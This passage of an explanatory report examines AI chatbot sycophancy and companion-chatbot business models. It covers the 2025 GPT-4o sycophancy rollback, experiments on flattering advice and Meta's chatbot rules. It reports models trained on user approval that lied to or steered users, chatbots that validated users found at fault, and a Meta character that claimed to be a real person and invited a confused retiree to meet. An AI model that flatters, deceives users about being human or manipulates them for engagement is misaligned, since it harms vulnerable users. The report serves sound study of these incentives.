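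Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted the 2%. Adding safety examples barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Filtering out bad conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and began talking customers out of the trip.

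The experiment used only simulated users, which the researchers designed to be exploitable. It therefore shows what this kind of training can produce, but provides little evidence of how often such results occur in commercial chatbots.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

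*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation that covered the episode, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymous. According to the investigation, engineers made many candidate versions and A/B tested the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. The standout became known internally as HH. Four employees said that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

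In its own account, OpenAI confirms that the people who tried the new version seemed to like it. It also lists "usage patterns" among what it examines in A/B tests, but it doesn't mention daily returns. The evidence that HH won partly on return visits therefore comes from the employees.

HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team told the newspaper that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI agrees that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing, where some testers worried more about tone and style. Both accounts could be accurate if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal test results, though neither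 the newspaper nor OpenAI says this happened.

OpenAI's written rules discouraged sycophancy, but its release checks included no specific test for it. Managers gave good metrics more weight than the testers' unease, a decision the company later called "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users soon complained of absurd praise. When one jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". More seriously, OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to limit the problem, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

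OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared that week and said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a quick thumbs-up, but it is still a form of approval, and Xiaoice's designers had relied on a similar safeguard.

OpenAI's second explanation, on 2 May, described the reward signals, the A/B test and the testers' doubts. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests looked good. Employees described the internal review more bluntly, saying the teams had concluded that training gave too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

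The rollback removed only part of the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, and didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI called GG more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic.

That makes the extra thumbs-up signal unlikely to have been the whole cause, since OpenAI says it introduced the signal with the April update. It is less clear how much earlier versions had relied on feedback from the buttons. OpenAI's first explanation describes such feedback as a normal part of training, but Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, took the second explanation to mean that the April update was the first to use it as an additional reward. Lowe, quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered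 it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

Reward signals can also discourage flattery. OpenAI trained GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, with a reward signal aimed at reducing sycophancy, according to the model's published documentation, cited in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026).

### How sycophantic replies affect judgement

Flattery can be hard to notice when a chatbot takes your side in a quarrel. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of such flattery in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 language models thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned 49% more often than people did. In disputes from a Reddit forum in which readers had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models sided with the user 51% of the time.

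Three experiments with 2,405 US participants then compared sycophantic replies with replies that told people they were at fault. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read one reply. In the third, they spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The table shows how much sycophancy changed scores on seven-point scales, with the percentage change in brackets.

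| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Repair meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. Neither a friendly tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI altered these effects. An exploratory analysis suggests that the results arose partly because the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

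Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality across the experiments. In the first experiment and the live chat, they also trusted the sycophantic model 6% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. A company that trained a model on such ratings, or chose between versions by how often users returned, would reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

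The choice of comparison limits these results. In the live chat, the non-sycophantic model was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Part of the difference may therefore come from a harsh chatbot making people contrite and annoyed. The experiments also had no group that thought about the conflict without a chatbot, so they can't show whether ordinary AI advice leaves people worse off than no advice.

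*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include such a group, and its results are more reassuring. About 1,500 people made decisions on matters such as investing, sharing money and public policy. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after chatting with an ordinary model, or after chatting with one instructed to be more sycophantic.

Of the ordinary model's arguments, 62% supported the user's initial leaning. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up about a fifth of a standard deviation closer together after talking to it than those who decided alone. Making the model more sycophantic removed most of that narrowing but didn't push people further apart than having no chat. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected AI advice to widen the gap.

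The most likely explanation is that the chatbot gave useful information and people partly discounted its agreement. That may not hold for a quarrel with a partner, where the chatbot has only one side's account. The chats also lasted about three minutes, and the users had no relationship with the chatbot, so Cheng and colleagues' live experiment is closer to how people confide in a companion.

### Sycophancy in 2026 models

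Most tests of sycophancy use a model's API, the connection for software developers, but the public mostly uses apps and websites. Klem and Peters (2026) compared the two kinds of access in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, using 57,000 replies to disputes from the same Reddit forum. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it validated a user whom readers had found at fault, softened its criticism or accepted the user's one-sided description. They also checked whether a model told both parties to a dispute that they were not to blame. The table shows the combined rates.

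| Model | Consumer website | API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

Some of these replies were probably just polite, since the total includes gentle criticism. Telling both sides of a dispute that they are right is harder to excuse as politeness. DeepSeek did this in 82% of disputes through the API but only 43% on its website, which explains its reversed result.

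The cause of the gap between the website and the API is unknown, but companies often give their consumer products extra instructions to be warm and supportive. Klem and Peters cite a 2026 study in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training models to be warmer can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. This finding may matter even more for companion products, because warmth is central to them.

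There is little sign that sycophancy is steadily increasing. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chatbots in September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, but there was no upward trend after 2024. They tested the models through APIs, so their results could miss changes that companies made only in their consumer products.

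User preferences may explain why the level has stayed fairly stable. In the same experiment, people found the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found that users also marked down candour. The study gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions and had 200 people discuss policy questions with it and another 198 use it for feedback on emails. The version told to put accuracy first held on to correct answers better when challenged, with 82% accuracy against 60% for the ordinary model, but participants rated it less respectful and less satisfying. They rated the two versions told to flatter no higher than the ordinary one.

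A company that follows user ratings would therefore have little reason to make an ordinary assistant more flattering, but making the assistant more candid could lower its ratings. Both studies gave set tasks to people recruited from a general research panel. People who seek out an adoring character such as Ani may want considerably more agreement than these participants did.

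## How companionship earns money

Companies make money from people's bonds with chatbots by selling subscriptions, showing advertising next to the chat, using what people say in it to target advertising elsewhere or train models, and keeping people on a larger platform that earns money from other things. The method a company relies on affects whether it wants users to chat for longer, reveal more about themselves or keep their subscriptions.

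### Subscriptions

When a company charges a flat monthly fee for a companion chatbot, each extra message a subscriber sends slightly reduces its profit. For example, if the fee is $30 and each message costs the company half a cent in computing, a subscriber who sends 600 messages a month leaves the company $27 after computing costs, and one who sends 6,000 leaves it nothing. These numbers are invented, because companies rarely disclose what a message costs them.

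The company gains $27 for each month the 600-message subscriber stays. If 10% of subscribers cancel each month, the expected length of a subscription is 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …, or 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 months. If only 5% cancel, it is 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 months. Halving the cancellation rate therefore doubles the company's expected gain from that subscriber, from $270 to $540.

The company could accept much longer chats in exchange for that gain. Over 20 months, it needs only $13.50 a month to match the original $270, and it still keeps that much from a subscriber who sends 3,300 messages a month. A stronger bond that halves cancellations is therefore profitable unless it also leads the subscriber to send more than five times as many messages. So under a flat fee, the company earns less from long chats but still profits from a bond that is hard to leave.

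The $30 price is realistic. In July 2025, xAI charged $30 a month for its SuperGrok plan and $300 for a higher plan (Willison, 2025). In March 2026 it added a $10 plan that allowed chats twice as long as the free tier's (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Since October, new customers have been offered a combined package, which costs $8 a month for Plus and $30 for Premium, according to SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026). The most expensive of its five plans costs $200, according to GadgetBond's *The X Subscription bundles Grok, Cursor, and X Premium into one plan* (2026). Each paid plan has a limited pool of usage, which protects the company from subscribers like the one who sends 6,000 messages.

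Musk has complained publicly about heavy users of a different product, Grok Bot, the company's agent for office work. When a customer's weekly allowance ran out four days early, he replied that the cost of serving Grok Bot had been "unsustainably high relative to revenue", according to *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026). An agent works through many steps for each request, so it costs far more to run than a chat with Ani. But SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, and every long conversation with Ani uses some that it could have rented out.

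A company can also keep subscribers by cutting the price. Novak (2026), in *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'*, obtained 153 complaints about Grok from the FTC and published some of them. Many were about how hard it was to cancel. One person who tried to cancel the $30-a-month plan reported being offered three months for $30 in total. In the invented example, a 600-message subscriber who pays $10 a month still leaves the company $7, which is better than losing the customer. Novak couldn't verify the complaints, and this one was about video generation, so it isn't evidence that attachment to a companion keeps people paying.

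Dedicated companion apps earn little by the standards of large technology companies. Public Citizen reports that the 337 apps in the Appfigures data were on course for just over $120 million in revenue in 2025, an average of about $360,000 each. SpaceX's AI division made $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and much of its growth came from renting out data centres. Capturing the whole companion app market would add little to a large company's revenue, although Public Citizen says the market had grown 500% in a year.

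That total leaves out people who pay for a general assistant partly because they are attached to it. In August 2025, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers, which gave people attached to that model a reason to buy a plan such as ChatGPT Plus, at $20 a month. It is not known how many people subscribed for that reason.

### Advertising next to the chat

Now suppose the companion is free and advertising brings in an average of 0.8 cents a message. Computing still costs half a cent, so the company keeps 0.3 cents per message. Its profit from the same users now varies widely with how many messages each one sends.

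| Messages a month | Left from a $30 subscription | Left from advertising |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | $27.00 | $1.80 |
| 3,300 | $13.50 | $9.90 |
| 6,000 | $0 | $18.00 |

Advertising makes the heaviest user, who was worthless as a subscriber, the most valuable. A company that depends on advertising therefore has a reason to prolong chats. In the farewell experiments, the curiosity hook drew three or four extra messages from people trying to leave, which would earn such a company about a cent each time.

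OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. The ads appear below answers on the free plan and the $8 Go plan. By October more than 100,000 advertisers were using the system, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put annualised ad revenue (what a year would bring at the current pace) at $1 billion at the end of August. The company's finance chief put it at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $3 billion rate may not last, because it was measured just after one of the busiest shopping days of the year.

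The hypothetical 0.8 cents a message is probably too high as an average. At launch, advertisers reportedly paid $60 per thousand views, or 6 cents a view (Search Engine Journal), so earning 0.8 cents a message would require an ad every seven or eight messages. If ChatGPT users still sent 18 billion messages a week, as they did in July 2025, $2 billion a year would come to roughly 0.2 cents a message. Traffic has probably grown since then, which would make the figure even lower.

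If a message costs half a cent, the average advertising revenue of 0.2 cents per message doesn't cover it, and OpenAI would save money if its free users wrote less. But that average includes subscribers who never see ads and countries where ads have only just started, so people who do see ads bring in more. Advertising gives OpenAI a reason to encourage longer chats only if one more message from someone who sees ads earns more than it costs, and outsiders can't calculate that without OpenAI's figures.

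Advertising revenue also depends on what users talk about. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses a language model to work out what someone wants over several turns of a conversation, then runs an auction among advertisers. A user planning a weekend in Vienna gives advertisers a clearer reason to bid than someone who spends three hours telling a chatbot about a bad day at work.

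Some of those three hours may also be off limits to ads. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* rules out ads near the topics of personal health, mental health and politics, and for accounts that OpenAI believes belong to people under 18. It doesn't mention loneliness, relationships or romantic role-play. A woman who tells ChatGPT that she is depressed should therefore see no ad, but a grocery ad would seem to fit the rules if she asks the persona she calls her boyfriend what they should cook tonight. The page doesn't explain how OpenAI classifies a conversation that moves between the two topics.

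Free ChatGPT users can turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages and lose tools such as image generation. OpenAI is in effect offering longer conversations in exchange for viewing ads. Someone who talks to ChatGPT for hours every evening has more reason than most to leave ads on.

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) includes the principle "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Public Citizen quotes Altman as writing in October 2025 that ChatGPT should act like a friend "only if you want it, not because we are usage-maxxing". The principle covers time spent but not whether people come back each day, and each visit is another chance to show an ad. Employees said the sycophantic April 2025 version had done well on daily returns.

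### Conversations as data

A company can earn advertising money from a chat without putting an ad in it. In *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?*, Zoltan (2026) checked the large chatbots in early December 2026.

| Chatbot | Ads in the chat | Use of conversations to choose ads |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On the Free and Go plans | The current chat, plus past chats and memory if personalisation is on |
| Microsoft Copilot | For signed-in users without Microsoft 365 | The current chat, plus chat history and memories if personalisation is on |
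| Meta AI | None | Chats shape ads on Facebook and Instagram, except in the EU, the UK and South Korea |
| Gemini app | None yet; Google was reportedly hiring someone to add them | Not by default |
| Grok | Promised to advertisers in August 2025; no launch found | Unknown |
| Claude | None; Anthropic pledged in February 2026 to stay ad-free | None |

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and ads they see on its platforms. Meta (2025) gives the example of someone who chats about hiking and then sees hiking groups and ads for boots. The policy covers prompts, replies and feedback across all of Meta's generative AI features, according to Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*. That wording seems broad enough to include Meta's companion characters as well as its general assistant.

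Under this arrangement, Meta gains more from what people reveal than from how long they talk. A ten-minute conversation about a planned move to another city could be worth more to it than a night of fantasy role-play. The features that encourage people to confide in a companion also help Meta learn what they might buy. Roytburg (2025) reported one expert's prediction that the next step would be chatbots designed to keep people talking. That is plausible, since people who talk longer usually reveal more, but a companion that asked better questions would serve Meta just as well.

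Meta says it doesn't show people ads based on conversations about topics such as religion, politics, health, sexual orientation or ethnic origin. It doesn't name loneliness, divorce or a row with a parent, which are common subjects in conversations with a companion. Nor does Meta make a similar promise about recommended posts and videos in its announcement. Zoltan found no setting that stops Meta from using the chats, though people who leave WhatsApp out of their shared Meta account settings can keep conversations there from influencing ads on Facebook and Instagram.

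In the autumn of 2026, Meta was still using adults' conversations with Meta AI for advertising, as it told a government review covered in the Japanese news report *Meta AIとの会話を広告に使用* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Google told the reviewers it doesn't use Gemini conversations for targeted ads. All four companies in the review keep people's data after they opt out of advertising, and may use it for other purposes.

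In June 2026 Meta announced that it would also use people's activity on other companies' websites and apps, which it already used for ads, to help personalise its AI's replies (Gangwar, 2026, *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites*). A chatbot that already has some information about what its user has been shopping for can seem more attentive than one that has to ask.

Conversations are also useful for training. Meta and Google told the Japanese reviewers that they train models on what people type to their assistants. Google's users can switch this off, while Meta AI has no such option in the chatbot and sends people to a separate process. Public Citizen argues that training on companion chats makes a model better at similar conversations, which attracts more users and produces more chats. Chai's experiments make this plausible, since the company learned from users' replies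 which drafts would keep them talking. It is hard to put a dollar value on the benefit because the company gets no separate payment for it.

Other companies may also learn something about these chats. Researchers at the Spanish institute IMDEA found that six of nine chatbots passed chat titles or links to outside trackers (Rijo, 2026, *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*). A title like "Coping after the break-up" can reveal a good deal even if the rest of the conversation stays private.

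### Keeping people on a larger platform

A large company can afford to lose money on a companion if it helps another part of the business. If a character on Instagram brings someone back every evening, Meta can show them ads in the feed before and after the chat. The length of the chat matters little to Meta, and a very long one could cost it money by keeping the person away from the feed. Meta has most to gain from frequent visits, so it is useful for a platform to have chatbots that message people first.

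The X Subscription similarly puts Grok and Grok Bot on one bill with Cursor, a coding tool, and the paid version of X. The company says the benefits in the $30 plan used to cost about $90 separately (Kanchwala, 2026, *X Launches Unified Subscription Bundling Grok, Cursor and Premium*). A subscriber who tires of Ani may keep paying for the coding tool, while someone attached to Ani has a reason to keep the whole package. The company therefore can't tell from a renewal alone how much a subscriber values the companion.

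Former employees told The Washington Post that xAI released its sexualised companions as part of a push for relevance (*Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*). In June 2026, The Information reported that two recent xAI employees estimated that "well over half" of Grok's traffic came from pornographic images and videos, adult role-play chats and other sexual uses (quoted in Gruber, 2026). According to Herald Corp, some people sent such requests to Grok's coding model, apparently because it was cheaper.

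This estimate comes from two people and combines companion chats with image and video generation, which involve no relationship. It also measures traffic rather than income, and one person making hundreds of free images adds a lot of traffic but no subscription. 24matins' *Grok* (2026), a French account of the same report, nevertheless infers that adult content could bring in a considerable part of xAI's revenue. The estimate is good evidence of demand for sexual material on Grok, but weak evidence that many people pay for Ani's companionship.

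### Does paying show that users benefit?

Buying a companion is voluntary, so many economists would start by assuming that people who buy one are better off for it. Someone renewing for a tenth month has used the product for nine and knows what it does for them better than a researcher or regulator could. They could have used a free chatbot, bought a game or put the money towards therapy. The product may also be worth more to them than its price, since a person who would have paid $50 and pays $30 is $20 better off. The gain could be very large for someone who is housebound or recently widowed, and people with plenty of friends are not in a good position to judge it worthless.

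Habit doesn't necessarily weaken this argument. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy showed that a person could sensibly take up something habit-forming if they foresaw how it would change what they later wanted and still judged it worthwhile. People take up running or learn the piano in much the same way.

The argument doesn't cover people who use a free, ad-supported companion, since they show only that they are willing to spend time on it. Even regular payments don't always show that a service is worth its price to the person paying. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), by Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier, studied nearly 8,000 members of three American health clubs. Members on a monthly contract of more than $70 went about four times a month, so they paid over $17 a visit when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. Those who stopped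 going typically took more than two months to cancel. The most profitable subscriber in the invented example, at nearly $30 a month, is someone who keeps paying for a companion but hardly opens it, and that person may get almost nothing in return.

Attachment also complicates the argument, because a person may pay to avoid the pain of leaving. Suppose a man gets $20 worth of enjoyment a month from a companion that costs $30 a month, and losing it would hurt him as much as losing $200. He would be $10 a month better off without it, but would need 20 months to make up for the pain of losing it. If he cares mainly about the coming year, he'll keep paying. His decision to renew is reasonable, though he might have been better off never starting.

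Self-control is another difficulty. Suppose an hour of late-night conversation gives someone comfort worth $3 to them, but leaves them tired the next day, which they would pay $4 to avoid. In the afternoon they would decide against it. At midnight, if they give the next day's tiredness only 70% of its full weight, it counts as $2.80 and they start chatting. Economists call this present bias. People who know they have it may want help sticking to the afternoon's plan, so one way to detect it is to offer people limits on their own future behaviour and see whether they use them.

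In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested whether people spend more time on social media than they want to. They installed an app on the Android phones of about 2,000 American adults and recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some participants could set their own daily limits, which took effect the next day. Without being paid to, these participants cut their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. If they had already been spending only as much time as they wanted, the limits should have made no difference.

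Another part of the experiment tested for habit. For about three weeks, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the apps. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments ended, it was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the control group, so the temporary change had partly altered what people wanted to do. The researchers fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of social media use.

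That leaves more than two-thirds of use explained by something else, so the study does not support the idea that people get nothing from these apps. But it does suggest that hours of use substantially overstate the benefit. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), an earlier experiment by Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Gentzkow, suggests that the price people put on an app can overstate its benefit too. The typical participant wanted about $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks, yet those who were paid to do so reported slightly higher wellbeing afterwards and continued to use Facebook less.

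The 31% figure may not apply to companion chatbots. A companion answers immediately at any hour, which could make it more tempting than a social feed. But people may value a conversation about their own life more than an hour of scrolling. For someone without close friends, the alternative could be an evening alone.

### What researchers would have to measure

Researchers could repeat these experiments with people who pay for a companion. They would first ask participants to predict how much they would use it over the next month, then compare the predictions with the app's records. If people regularly used it more than they had planned, they would either have misjudged how much they would enjoy it or have trouble limiting themselves. Offering a usage limit that starts the next day would help separate these explanations, because people who were merely enjoying themselves would have little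 reason to set one. OpenAI's ad-free option with fewer messages can't serve as this test, since people may choose it just to avoid ads.

Researchers would also need to know what people would pay before they became attached. They could ask new users the most they would pay, using a method that commits users to a real purchase, and ask again after three and six months. If the amount rose, the companion might have become more useful, or leaving it might have become more painful. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to pay a randomly chosen group of willing users to take a break, then record their sleep, mood and time with other people.

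The length of the break matters more for companions than it did for Facebook. Someone who has lost a partner, even a simulated one, may feel worse for several weeks, so researchers running a four-week study could mistake grief for proof that the companion had been good for them. They would need to follow people for several months and then ask what they would pay to have the companion back. If most would pay about as much as before and had felt worse throughout, the payments would be good evidence of benefit. If they felt better and no longer wanted it, much of the earlier price would have reflected the difficulty of leaving.

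## What companies chose when growth and safety conflicted

A company's business model determines what it would gain from a stronger bond with users, but its managers decide whether to pursue that gain when their own staff advise against it. Some of these decisions at Meta and OpenAI became public through leaks, lawsuits and interviews with employees, while Microsoft announced its choice itself.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

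In August 2025 Reuters published parts of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. It defined which replies the people building and training Meta's chatbots should treat as acceptable. The rules covered the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved them, according to the Reuters report, which Global News carried as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

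Meta's rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and included sample dialogue for romantic role-play with a minor. A chatbot could also praise a child's looks (one example involved an eight-year-old), but it could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed these passages after Reuters asked about them, and its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said those policies already prohibited such conversations but acknowledged that Meta had enforced them inconsistently.

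The worked examples and the cut-off at 13 suggest that someone had thought about where the line should be, though a mistake could survive in a document that long. Meta also knew about the problem before August. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported in April that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with teenagers. The South Carolina Attorney General (2025) wrote to Meta in May about similar conversations, and complained that the company's guide for parents didn't mention romantic role-play. After the Reuters report, a letter from the Office of Senator Markey repeated an earlier request that Meta keep minors off its chatbots.

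Meta kept the rules that let chatbots give false information and engage in romantic role-play with adults. Its rules also did not restrict chatbots from telling users that they were real people or proposing to meet. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) describes the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man who had suffered a stroke and had recently become confused. He had exchanged messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a character that Meta itself had created. It told him it was real, flirted with him and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he fell while hurrying to catch a train there, and he died three days later.

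The chat opened with a warning that AI had generated the messages, but the character's first few texts pushed it off the screen. Wongbandue repeatedly asked whether Billie was real, and his daughter thought he would probably have stayed at home if it had said no. We can't tell from one death how often such conversations cause harm, and his confusion made him unusually vulnerable. But Meta could have banned its characters from claiming to be human and still allowed romantic role-play, so it is hard to see what important benefit it gained by not doing so. Four months after he died, a Reuters reporter found that Meta's characters were still claiming to be real and suggesting dates.

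Current and former employees told Horwitz that the rules reflected Meta's emphasis on engagement. Two people said Mark Zuckerberg scolded managers in 2024 for moving too cautiously on companions and was unhappy that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Futurism, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that he also wanted chatbots to use people's profile data to keep conversations going. Meta did not comment to Reuters on Zuckerberg's instructions.

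### What the New Mexico documents show about Zuckerberg

New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta over harm to children revealed more about these discussions in January 2026. According to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to companions that safety staff had warned could have sexual interactions. Aaj News' *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026), a longer version of the same report, describes the main documents.

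| Date | Document | Content |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Messages between Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy, and Antigone Davis, global safety head | Both opposed letting adults create romantic characters under the age of 18 |
| February 2024 | Message from an unnamed employee | Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations for "at least younger teens" and to stop adults from having romances with under-age characters |
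| 20 February 2024 | Summary of a meeting | Zuckerberg wanted rules "less restrictive than proposed" and "racier conversation" for adults |
| March 2024 | Messages between two employees | Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls, and staff were working on romance chatbots that under-18s could use |

Zuckerberg apparently agreed with Sinha and Davis on the point that most worried them. In Meta's defence, Stone said that even the documents New Mexico had selected showed Zuckerberg ordering limits on explicit chatbots for younger users. He accused the state of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture".

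There is stronger evidence that Zuckerberg resisted other limits. An employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for a way for parents to turn the chatbots off, but that generative AI managers had refused, citing his decision. The limit he did favour applied to explicit conversations, so it could still allow romantic ones, and the words "at least" leave it unclear what he intended for older teenagers. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, also thought the approach was unwise. He worried that sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked whether Meta wanted its products "to be known for" that.

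The documents that the state cited in January are other people's accounts of what Zuckerberg wanted, and he wrote none of them. A manager who opposed parental controls could have overstated how firmly Zuckerberg had ruled them out. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) ruled against Meta in August but doesn't settle what he wanted. Its findings of fact deal mainly with Facebook and Instagram. Their only paragraph on chatbots is short, refers to an expert's testimony about sexualised conversations and doesn't discuss who approved them. The judge nevertheless ordered oversight of Meta's chatbots, according to DW, and Meta said it would appeal.

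Whatever Zuckerberg decided in 2024, Meta eventually imposed a stricter limit than its staff had proposed in these messages. The week before the documents became public, it suspended teenagers' access to AI characters until it had a new version ready. By then it faced a trial, criticism in Congress and months of bad publicity. Meta gave up some teenage use under that pressure, but this doesn't show that it would have done so on its safety staff's advice alone.

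### Zuckerberg's case for AI friends

Zuckerberg has defended companions mainly as a way to meet a need. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2025 that the average American had fewer than three friends and wanted many more, perhaps 15. He thought AI companions would probably add to people's social lives rather than replace human relationships as the technology improved and the stigma faded. He also argued that when users value a product that critics think is bad for them, the users are usually right and the critics don't understand the benefit.

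This is close to the economist's argument for trusting people's choices, and it is somewhat persuasive for adults. But people who want more friends don't necessarily want simulated ones, so the gap between having three friends and wanting 15 is weak evidence of demand for Meta's characters. Whether companions fill any of that gap depends on how they affect the people who use them.

The argument also fits poorly with the reported decision on parental controls. According to the summary of the February 2024 meeting, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to present its policy around "general principles of choice and non-censorship". Letting parents turn the chatbots off would have given families another choice without restricting what any adult could discuss. The likely drawback for Meta was that some parents would have turned them off.

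### OpenAI's drive for more daily users

OpenAI faced a similar conflict before it had a chatbot of its own. In 2020 Replika was running its companions on OpenAI's language model, and many users had fallen in love with them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes responded with detailed, disturbing guidance. Krueger and some colleagues thought letting Replika use the technology was too risky, while others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content.

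That decision lost OpenAI one customer, when it was mainly a research company. Its priorities changed after ChatGPT became popular. In early 2023 it hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used the chatbot. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial because researchers were used to judging their work by how impressive it was. By April 2025, the month of the sycophantic update, the share of people who came back each day or week had become an important measure.

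In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back more against delusional ideas. This is the clearest case of a large company shipping a less flattering model to nearly all its users. Some of the users who protested the switch found GPT-5 colder. OpenAI had several reasons to release it, including its better performance at other tasks, so the launch doesn't show that the company knowingly accepted losing users for the sake of their wellbeing.

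In October Turley declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees with access to OpenAI's internal messages. He told staff that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

A company can reach such a goal by attracting new users or by getting existing ones to come back on more days. If 100 people each open an app two days a week, it averages about 29 daily users. Raising that by 5% takes five more people like them, or one extra day of use every ten weeks from each of the original 100. So the target itself didn't require anyone to become dependent on ChatGPT. It was also modest for a service that had doubled its weekly users since February.

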